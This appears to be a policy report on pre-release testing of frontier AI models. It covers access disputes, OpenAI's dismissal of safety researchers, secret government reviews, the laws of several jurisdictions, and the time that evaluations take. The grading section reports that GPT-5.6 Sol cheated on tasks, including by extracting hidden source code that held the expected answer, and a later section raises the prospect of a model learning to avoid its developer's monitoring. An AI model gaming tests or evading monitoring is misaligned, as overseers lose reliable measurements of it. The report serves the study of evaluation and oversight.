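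UK AISI faces a difficulty because most of the companies it relies on are American. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

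Anthropic had apparently complied already. It did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to UK AISI, which was still waiting to test it while the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

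On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request and that American developers could again give the British government early access to their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news and interpreted it as a softer American stance on international safety work. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. The reversal did not give UK AISI a right of access to any model. Companies may still decline, and the White House could again ask them to wait.

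Even a short wait can use up a lot of testing time. Suppose a company finishes a model 40 days before its planned launch. American testers need 30 days and British testers need 20. If both start at once, the company has all the results after

max(30, 20) = 30 days,

which leaves it ten days to fix what they have found. If the British team has to wait for the Americans to finish, the results take

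30 + 20 = 50 days.

The company then has to postpone the launch by ten days or give the British team half the time it needs. Pressure to launch on schedule makes it tempting to cut the testing short, so the team that tests last will probably lose the most time. The June order's window of up to 30 days makes this problem worse if the US government treats the British institute as one of the trusted partners that have to wait for the window to end.

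Testing in sequence has some advantages. Fewer people have access to the model at any one time, which makes a leak less likely. The company's engineers can support one team at a time. The second team can concentrate on what the first missed, but only if the first shares its findings. Sometimes the company also repairs the model between the two rounds, so the second team tests a better version, though someone may then have to repeat the first team's tests.

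The two institutes have shown that they can work together. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, then published joint reports. The administration's concern about American networks is a good reason to be careful about giving many outside organisations a model, but a weaker reason to delay an allied government's testers, who are looking for the same dangers and might find one the Americans miss.

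### Independent evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals

METR and Apollo Research have even less leverage than the government institutes. They lack government backing, so each has to negotiate access with the company whose model it wants to test. The company decides which version to supply, when to supply it, and how much to disclose about the model's training. Evaluators usually accept a confidentiality agreement in return for access.

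*Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) states that METR worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to review and approve the report before publication. METR noted that this review requirement did not apply to any other report on its website at the time.

METR could read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. Those answers mattered because a model's reasoning is useful evidence of its intentions only if the developer has not trained the model to make that reasoning look harmless, and an outsider cannot establish this by sending the model test questions. In exchange, OpenAI could object to how METR worded its results. Readers of such a report have to trust that the evaluator would have refused to publish a misleading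 version.

Either side can usually end an arrangement like this, and a company can do so by not offering its next model. Evaluators need access to do their work, so they have a reason to avoid offending the companies they assess, even when no contract restricts their conclusions. But they also risk their reputation if they go easy on a company. Published terms help readers judge which pressure is stronger. For example, Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports expressly allow them to criticise the company in public.

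A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 also raised the question of what a company's staff may tell an evaluator. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

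The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts partly overlap, because Korbak could have been doing assigned work with METR and still have broken a rule about what to send or how to send it. Companies have legitimate secrets, and good motives do not entitle an employee to disclose all of them. But if the rules were unclear, or if OpenAI enforced them more strictly because the information was embarrassing, the dismissals would have punished the kind of openness that outside testing needs. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the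 policies to decide between these explanations.

Whichever account is right, the dispute could make outside testing less effective. Evaluators depend on employees to explain how a model was built, point out strange behaviour and correct mistaken assumptions. If employees believe that a badly judged message to an evaluator could get them fired, they will probably send fewer messages and have lawyers review more of them. Evaluators would then learn less from the same formal access. A written list of what staff may share, agreed with the evaluator in advance, would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who answer questions.

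### When the government keeps its findings secret

A few days after President Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model assessments. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), an opinion article by an AI governance consultant, repeats this claim from an earlier report.

ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, which is consistent with the claim but does not prove it. The draft that NIST has opened for comment does not contradict the claim, because it covers measuring AI's effects rather than a particular company's model. The center has probably become much less open about its assessments, but the evidence that someone ordered it to is weaker.

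The new federal review's evaluation standards are classified, and the White House did not publish the framework after finalising it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

An unpublished review can still prevent harm. The developer can fix a weakness in the safeguards without telling the public. If the model finds a flaw in widely used software, officials can warn its maintainers. Secrecy helps in both cases because a detailed public report would also be useful to attackers. Secrecy may also make companies more willing to take part, since they risk less embarrassment, and this matters a lot when participation is voluntary.

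However, a secret review gives the public no independent reason to trust a model. Customers cannot find out whether it passed easily, passed after repairs, or went on sale despite a warning. Other scientists cannot check whether the tests were any good. Rival developers may repeat a mistake that CAISI has already found elsewhere. The company also loses one reason to fix a problem, because only the government will find out if it doesn't.

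Secrecy can make a review misleading. De Mooy notes that the government could encourage companies to take part by letting them say that their models had successfully completed a security review. If the findings are secret, a buyer cannot tell whether "completed" means that the testers were satisfied or only that they ran out of time. A company can publish the government's findings in a system card if its agreement permits, but it chooses which ones to include.

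De Mooy proposes keeping the technical findings classified but publishing the existence, length and outcome of each review. The government would release yearly counts of models reviewed, give Congress unclassified summaries, and promptly announce any restriction on a model along with its basis. Export controls are a precedent, since the government has long published the performance levels at which they apply to computing hardware while keeping its assessment methods secret.

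This division seems sensible because a notice that CAISI tested a model for 18 days and asked for repairs would give an attacker very little help, but would let customers ask the company whether it had made the repairs. Some companies might object that even a brief notice could hurt sales or reveal an unannounced product. The government could avoid revealing a product early by waiting until launch day to publish the notice. The objection about sales is harder to address while testing remains voluntary, because a company that expects an unfavourable notice can decline the test.

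## What the law requires before release, and for which models

Most laws on advanced AI let a company release a model without permission. The company must produce a document about the model, usually by launch day, and officials can punish it afterwards if the document is missing or false. China is the main exception. In practice, a company there must complete a government filing before it offers a generative AI service to the public.

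A law that requires only a document doesn't need a speed clause, because the company doesn't have to wait for anyone to approve the model. The deadlines in these laws therefore apply mostly to the company and hardly ever to a reviewer.

The table compares the EU's AI Act, three American state laws, a federal draft called the Great American AI Act, and the Chinese rules. The state laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315).

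| Law | Trigger | What is due | When | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the European Commission | Notification, then a model report | Notification within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will; report by launch, or up to 15 business days later | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
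| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Report on the model | Before or at deployment | The public | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | Report on the model | Before or at deployment, from 2027 | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Report on the model; yearly audit | Report before or at deployment, from 2027; audits from 2028 | The public; two state bodies also get the audit | $3 million per violation |
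| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier models; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Report on the model; audit | Report before or at deployment | The public; CAISI gets the audit | $1 million a day |
| China's generative AI measures | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people, whatever its size | Security assessment and filing | Before public launch, in practice | Provincial, then national internet regulator | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |

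### The European notification and model report

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This risk comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and could have a significant effect across the EU, for example on public health or security. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold.

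A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the notice can arrive while the model is still in training. No other law in the table gives officials such an early warning about a particular model. But the notice doesn't start a review period, and the company can keep training while the Commission reads it.

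The Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attack, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Most of the detail on how to do this is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and which companies may sign to help show that they comply, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must find another way to meet them. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign.

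The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes close to holding models back by default. A company that signs the code may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary keep it off the market. However, the company makes this determination itself, using criteria it wrote. The AI Office sees the criteria in advance, but the company doesn't need the office to agree with the result.

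The criteria are part of a wider safety framework. The company must approve this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

The chapter also says that evaluation teams should get enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. As an example of adequate time, it says that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and methods. This is the closest that any of the Western laws comes to a minimum review window, but because it is only an example, a company could argue that a familiar test on a familiar kind of model needs less time.

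The same standard applies to outside testers, whom a company must normally involve. The company can skip outside testing only if the new model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

The company sends the model report to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The report covers the test results, the safeguards, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the company's reasons for going ahead. It can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report has to contain the reasons for going ahead and any material changes in the wider risk landscape,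 but it can leave out the detailed test results and the outside evaluators' reports. Officials may therefore have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for about three weeks, while customers are already using the model.

Suppose Northlight, the invented company from earlier, learns on 1 February 2027 that its model Heron will pass 10^25 operations, and plans a European launch on 1 June. It must notify the Commission by 15 February. If it notifies on that day, its framework must be ready by 15 March. To give testers 20 business days before launch, it must grant them access by 4 May, ignoring public holidays. The full report is due on 1 June, or on 22 June if the AI Office accepts a delay. Northlight does not have to wait for an answer at any point in this process.

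If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case, such as by giving it new tools or more training, it must repeat the full assessment and finish updating the report before the changed version goes on sale. The company must send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, so the update may again arrive after launch. For its most capable models, a company must also provide an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a better one will replace it within a month, or it is no more dangerous than a model already assessed.

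This is stricter than a rule triggered only by a new product name, because a developer can make an existing model much more capable through further training. But the company still decides whether a change is big enough to matter.

### What Brussels can enforce

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, notes that models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

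The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order companies to fix problems, and fine them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes these powers as applying before release, which may be right. The Commission can use them to investigate a model that worries it and, in a serious case, restrict its sale. It doesn't routinely examine every model, and a company that hasn't heard from the Commission is free to launch.

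The AI Office began enforcement by sending model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

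The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the AI Act, did not change this timetable for general-purpose models. The Commission confirmed that enforcement against model providers would start on time, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Omnibus did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as recruitment and medical devices. The rules for standalone high-risk systems moved to 2 December 2027 and those for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Headlines about Europe "delaying the AI Act" are therefore misleading about pre-release review. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

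OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face showed how much the system depends on what companies disclose. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Under the Code, a company has to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. But the breach became public in July, a few weeks before the Commission could fine companies for failing to meet their duties, so a similar incident today would be a better test of the law.

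### The American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

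SB 53 contains no review period, so a company could publish its report and release the model at the same time. California also doesn't set a safety standard that models have to meet. Large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, which they then have to follow.

That last duty gives SB 53 more force than a normal disclosure rule. If a large developer promises in its framework to hold back a dangerous model, it can be fined up to $1 million for breaking that promise, though this is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to ignore its own policy but not much harder to weaken it, and developers risk less by keeping their promises vague.

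California also requires large developers to send its emergency services office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These could alert officials to a model before its release, but the office has no power to stop the company from using or releasing it.

The best argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to avoid choosing between acting too early, which can lock in bad policy, and waiting for evidence, which can leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure produces the evidence that later laws will need. Companies design the safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and government checks their claims. The checking is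 currently weak, and Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Without one, the state has little to compare a company's report against.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given courts a standard for judging a release, though the bill didn't create a reviewer or a review period. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no review period either.

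Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as substantially modelled on the other two laws, and most of it also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition to those laws is a compulsory yearly audit by an independent third party. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

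Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor's report has to evaluate whether the company substantially complies with the act and whether its internal controls work. This is narrower than testing each model, which some coverage suggests by calling these "safety audits of AI models". An auditor could usefully find that a company skipped tests it had promised. But audit dates don't depend on release dates, so a model released just after one audit could be on sale for most of a year before the next. The company has to publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

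Since no official checks the test results before release, employees may be the only people able to notice a false report early. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and brief directors every quarter. California also protects whistleblowers, and covered employees there can sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

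### The federal draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It has no legal force. They wanted to gather comments before formally introducing a bill (Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The draft federal act copies state laws on the timing of release. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says that developers must publish a report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model. It mentions no period for the government to examine the model. The act would make CAISI a permanent body in law, with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. CAISI would evaluate AI systems, but the summary mentions no power to approve a release.

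The audits would cover more than those in Illinois. CAISI would license independent verification organisations, and each large developer would have to hire one. The auditor would check that the company follows its framework and assess whether the framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so following a weak framework would no longer be enough.

These auditors would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Most firms might refuse the work without that protection, because a single disaster could bankrupt them. But an immune auditor that missed something obvious would face only damage to its reputation and the possible loss of its licence. The system would work only if CAISI were willing to revoke licences, and CAISI currently has no permanent leader.

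The draft would also override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, for three years after it passed. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says this could displace all three state laws. That is arguable, because the draft leaves alone state laws on the use or deployment of AI. A duty to publish a report at deployment looks like a deployment rule, while a duty to write a framework for assessing risks during training looks more like a development rule. Courts might therefore keep SB 53's reporting duty and strike out its framework duty.

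### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. This requirement would apply to any general chatbot. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only for research or internally.

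The company first tests its own system. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions and must test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The company submits its results to the provincial office of the regulator, which can run its own tests before passing the application to the national office.

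The filing is a real pre-release review that puts release on hold by default, but it mainly covers what the model will say. The listed risks include undermining state power and violating "core socialist values", as well as discrimination, privacy violations and commercial wrongdoing. Passing the review is therefore not good evidence that a model can't help with a cyber-attack.

There is little evidence on how long China's review takes. Under the country's earlier rules on algorithms, the regulator has 30 working days, about six weeks, to register a complete application, but that limit does not cover the testing and resubmission that generative AI services go through. An employee of one Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the process had taken months. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked other companies for advice and passed on its second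 attempt. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, more than five months later, but the rules for generative AI were introduced during that period, so the review itself was shorter.

The regulator had completed filings for 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, or about 20 a month. The system can therefore handle many applications, but these figures don't measure how long each one waited. An app that uses a model already on the register can go through a lighter local registration. This saves time for most new products, but companies with new models of their own still face the long wait.

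### Models that fall below the threshold

The American laws assume that a dangerous model takes an enormous amount of computing to train. Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 make this assumption doubtful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used considerably fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier.

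Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the number also includes training after the initial phase, in a post shared in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 counts that later training too, so if Anthropic had left it out, the legal total might have been above the threshold after all.

Take the version of Heron trained on half the text, at 9 × 10^25 operations. It is nine times over the EU's threshold:

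(9 × 10^25) ÷ 10^25 = 9.

So Northlight would have to notify the Commission, test the model and send a report. But Heron falls 10% short of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, and the reporting duty in President Biden's revoked order would not have applied to it either. In China the figure would make no difference, because the rules there apply to services offered to the public.

If Heron falls below 10^26, Northlight doesn't owe a report on it. But if Northlight has trained another model above the threshold, it is still a frontier developer and must still publish a framework if its revenue is high enough. If Heron is the largest model it has ever trained, the state laws don't apply to Northlight at all. Anthropic has probably trained at least one model above the threshold. Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions, and someone replying to backslashN's post guessed that they include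 the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable.

Other developers seem to use more computing. Our World in Data, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the highest figure in its database. A threshold of 10^26 would cover that model. Such a rule can exempt a company because it trains efficiently, even if its model is as dangerous as a rival's that used twice the computing.

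Anthropic's McCandlish has also warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. This makes the recommendation somewhat more credible, although Anthropic already publishes reports on its models and so would not have to change much.

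Lowering the number to 10^25 would help, but perhaps not for long. Suppose developers learn to get the same ability from a third of the computing each year, the rate in Anthropic's own example of normal progress. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would then drop below 10^25 after

log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years.

Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same level of danger, and each cut would subject more companies to the law whose models are harmless by the standards of the day.

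Revenue thresholds sensibly spare small companies the cost of compliance, but a company's income last year is a poor guide to the risks of the model it is about to release. A well-funded start-up with no products could train a very dangerous model. In California it would have to produce the basic report if training took more than 10^26 operations, but not the risk assessments. If it trained as efficiently as Anthropic, it might stay below that threshold and have to produce neither.

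A trigger based on what the model can do, like the classified threshold in the US order of June 2026, avoids both problems. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether it needs a review, and a company that tests its model poorly may conclude that it doesn't need one. The strongest reason to keep computing as a first filter is that it can be estimated before training starts. Regulators would also have the power to add models that prove more capable than their size suggests, as in the EU, where the Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold.

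All of these numbers come from the companies. Most laboratories keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, and Epoch AI has no estimate for about half of the notable models it tracks, including many of the newest. A state official who suspected that a model had crossed 10^26 operations would have trouble proving it from public information. California's definitions may go out of date, so the state's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change them.

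## What testers can find in the time they get

The EU's Code of Practice gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to test a model. METR (2026) had ten for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. How much testers can do in either period depends on the steps of an evaluation, some of which take days to produce a result.

### Where the days go

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. METR gives the model more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve that predicts success from task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. One such measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks,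 according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Before they can test an unreleased model, testers have to set up controls on who can use it and debug an interface that may behave in unfamiliar ways. Hiring more testers probably doesn't speed this up much, because they often have to wait for the developer's engineers to answer questions.

They then use a small set of practice tasks to get the best performance they can from the model. They choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work, and adjust it when the model fails for reasons unrelated to its ability. The choice of scaffold can change the result a great deal. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold and less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The comparison is rough because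 infrastructure problems kept METR from running both on exactly the same tasks. Still, a team with time to try only the Codex scaffold would have badly underestimated the model.

More staff can try several scaffolds at once, but each adjustment depends on what went wrong in the previous attempt. Extra computing has limits too. METR let the model use up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only a modest benefit beyond five million.

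The main runs come next. METR had 170 tasks in November 2025, and its standard method makes six attempts at each:

170 × 6 = 1,020 runs.

In theory these take about a day because they can run side by side, but METR has to restart some of them when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

More computing power speeds up the test runs more than any other step, but they are already one of the shortest steps. A ten-day evaluation might include two days for access, three for adjusting the scaffold, one for the runs, two for restarts and two for checking the results. If extra computing power made the runs ten times faster, the evaluation would still take 9.1 days.

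Computing is more valuable when testers use it to repeat a difficult test. The UK institute has a simulated network called Cooling Tower, in which a model has to carry out a complete cyber-attack by itself. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes. A tester who had run Mythos Preview once would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail. Even ten failures leave considerable doubt, since a model that succeeds 26% of the time will fail ten times in a row about once in 20:

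0.74^10 ≈ 0.05.

### Grading, safeguards and repairs

After the runs, people have to decide which successes are genuine. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which the model may have cheated, which reduces how much people have to read. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide the scores.

How testers count runs in which a model cheats has become much more important. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting those runs as successes would have raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which METR said would not have changed its conclusions. Seven months later, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted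 cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these figures robust.

METR's one to two weeks cover only this measurement. A full review also has to test the safeguards by attacking them. More staff help because different people think of different attacks, and an AI system can produce many variations on each. But this work has no natural end. If nobody has broken the safeguards by the tenth day, the safeguards may be strong, or the testers may not have thought of the right attack yet.

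Writing up the results can take a while because the developer may need to review or approve the text. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of its models. More computing power or a larger testing team would not shorten this wait.

If the developer repairs a flaw, testers have to check that the repair works and hasn't caused a new problem. They can rerun automated tests fairly quickly, since they already have access and a working scaffold, but they need to try new attacks on a new safeguard. In the earlier example, Northlight patched its model Heron on day 15 of a 20-day window. That left the testers one working week, the shortest time in METR's range for a single measurement.

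Preparation can save more time than any of these measures. Testers can write tasks, recruit experts and agree on legal terms before a model is ready. A standing team could start testing on the first day of the window, while a team assembled for one model might spend half of it getting organised.

### How much time evaluators have had

METR's reports offer the clearest public record of testing times, though it has gaps. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, the same as for Mythos 5.1. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, METR (2026) ran a minimal set of tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to the model's abilities. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) published its summary on 9 November but dated its observations 23 September, 47 days earlier.

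In the table, a dash means that the access period is not known.

| Model | Report | Days of access | Limits METR reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR, November 2025 | – | No like-for-like comparison of scaffolds; at least seven tasks had problems |
| Claude Mythos 5 | METR, June 2026 | – | 38 hard software tasks could not establish an upper limit |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR, June 2026 | – | Cheating made the time horizon unreliable; testing focused on capabilities, not alignment |
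| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR, September 2026 | 10 business days | Preliminary; relied mainly on information from Anthropic and earlier trends |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR, September 2026 | 10 business days | Preliminary; five tasks; no assessment of alignment |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR, November 2026 | – | Tested an early snapshot; had only some of the internal information later available |

It is hard to find out how long the two government institutes and Apollo Research had to test a model, even when it is public knowledge that they tested it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK institute (AISI), reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Apollo had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR had ten days, but AISI and Apollo may have had more or less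 time.

With so little time, an evaluator relies on the developer's own evidence. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks how AI affects the company's research. METR supplemented this with its own tests. This may have been a sensible use of ten days, because Anthropic knew things about the model that no outsider could have measured in that time. But it made METR's findings less independent, and if Anthropic had misunderstood the model, METR might well have repeated the mistake.

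METR has also carried out much longer assessments. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one that ran from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. The second investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR refers readers of its Mythos 5.2 summary to this report for a broader view, because the assessment drew on much more internal information.

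Even then, much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were still very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. More time and access clearly improved METR's understanding but did much less for the public's.

Some questions require a different kind of access more than extra days. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported bad behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, because this suggested the company would notice something worse. If a later model seems better behaved, it may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. METR thinks testers can't determine which in a traditional pre-deployment test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

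### The shortened tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some researchers at OpenAI said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. One tester called the approach "reckless" and thought the company should have been growing more cautious.

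OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke defended the shorter tests by pointing to automation, and METR's account of its own testing partly supports his argument. If a thousand runs take about a day, a company with a prepared set of tests and its own engineers on hand could learn a lot in less than a week, without the access delays METR faced.

But people still have to judge doubtful runs, and the GPT-5.6 Sol results show how much can depend on those judgements. The comparison with GPT-4 is also imperfect, because six months of access doesn't mean six months of continuous work. The reports are stronger evidence that testers felt rushed than that OpenAI missed a particular danger.

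### Why longer tasks take longer to test

Models are improving faster than evaluators can easily build tests for them. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. They also write, in the report's full title, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

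Part of the difficulty is that most of METR's older tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model passes nearly every task, testers can tell that it is very capable, but they need harder tasks to find out how capable.

Harder tasks take longer to run. An agent that works four times as fast as a human expert needs eight hours for a task that takes the expert 32 hours, and 50 hours for one that takes the expert 200. Testers can run many tasks at the same time, but they can't split one long task among several computers if each step depends on the last. If the system crashes after 45 hours, they lose almost two days.

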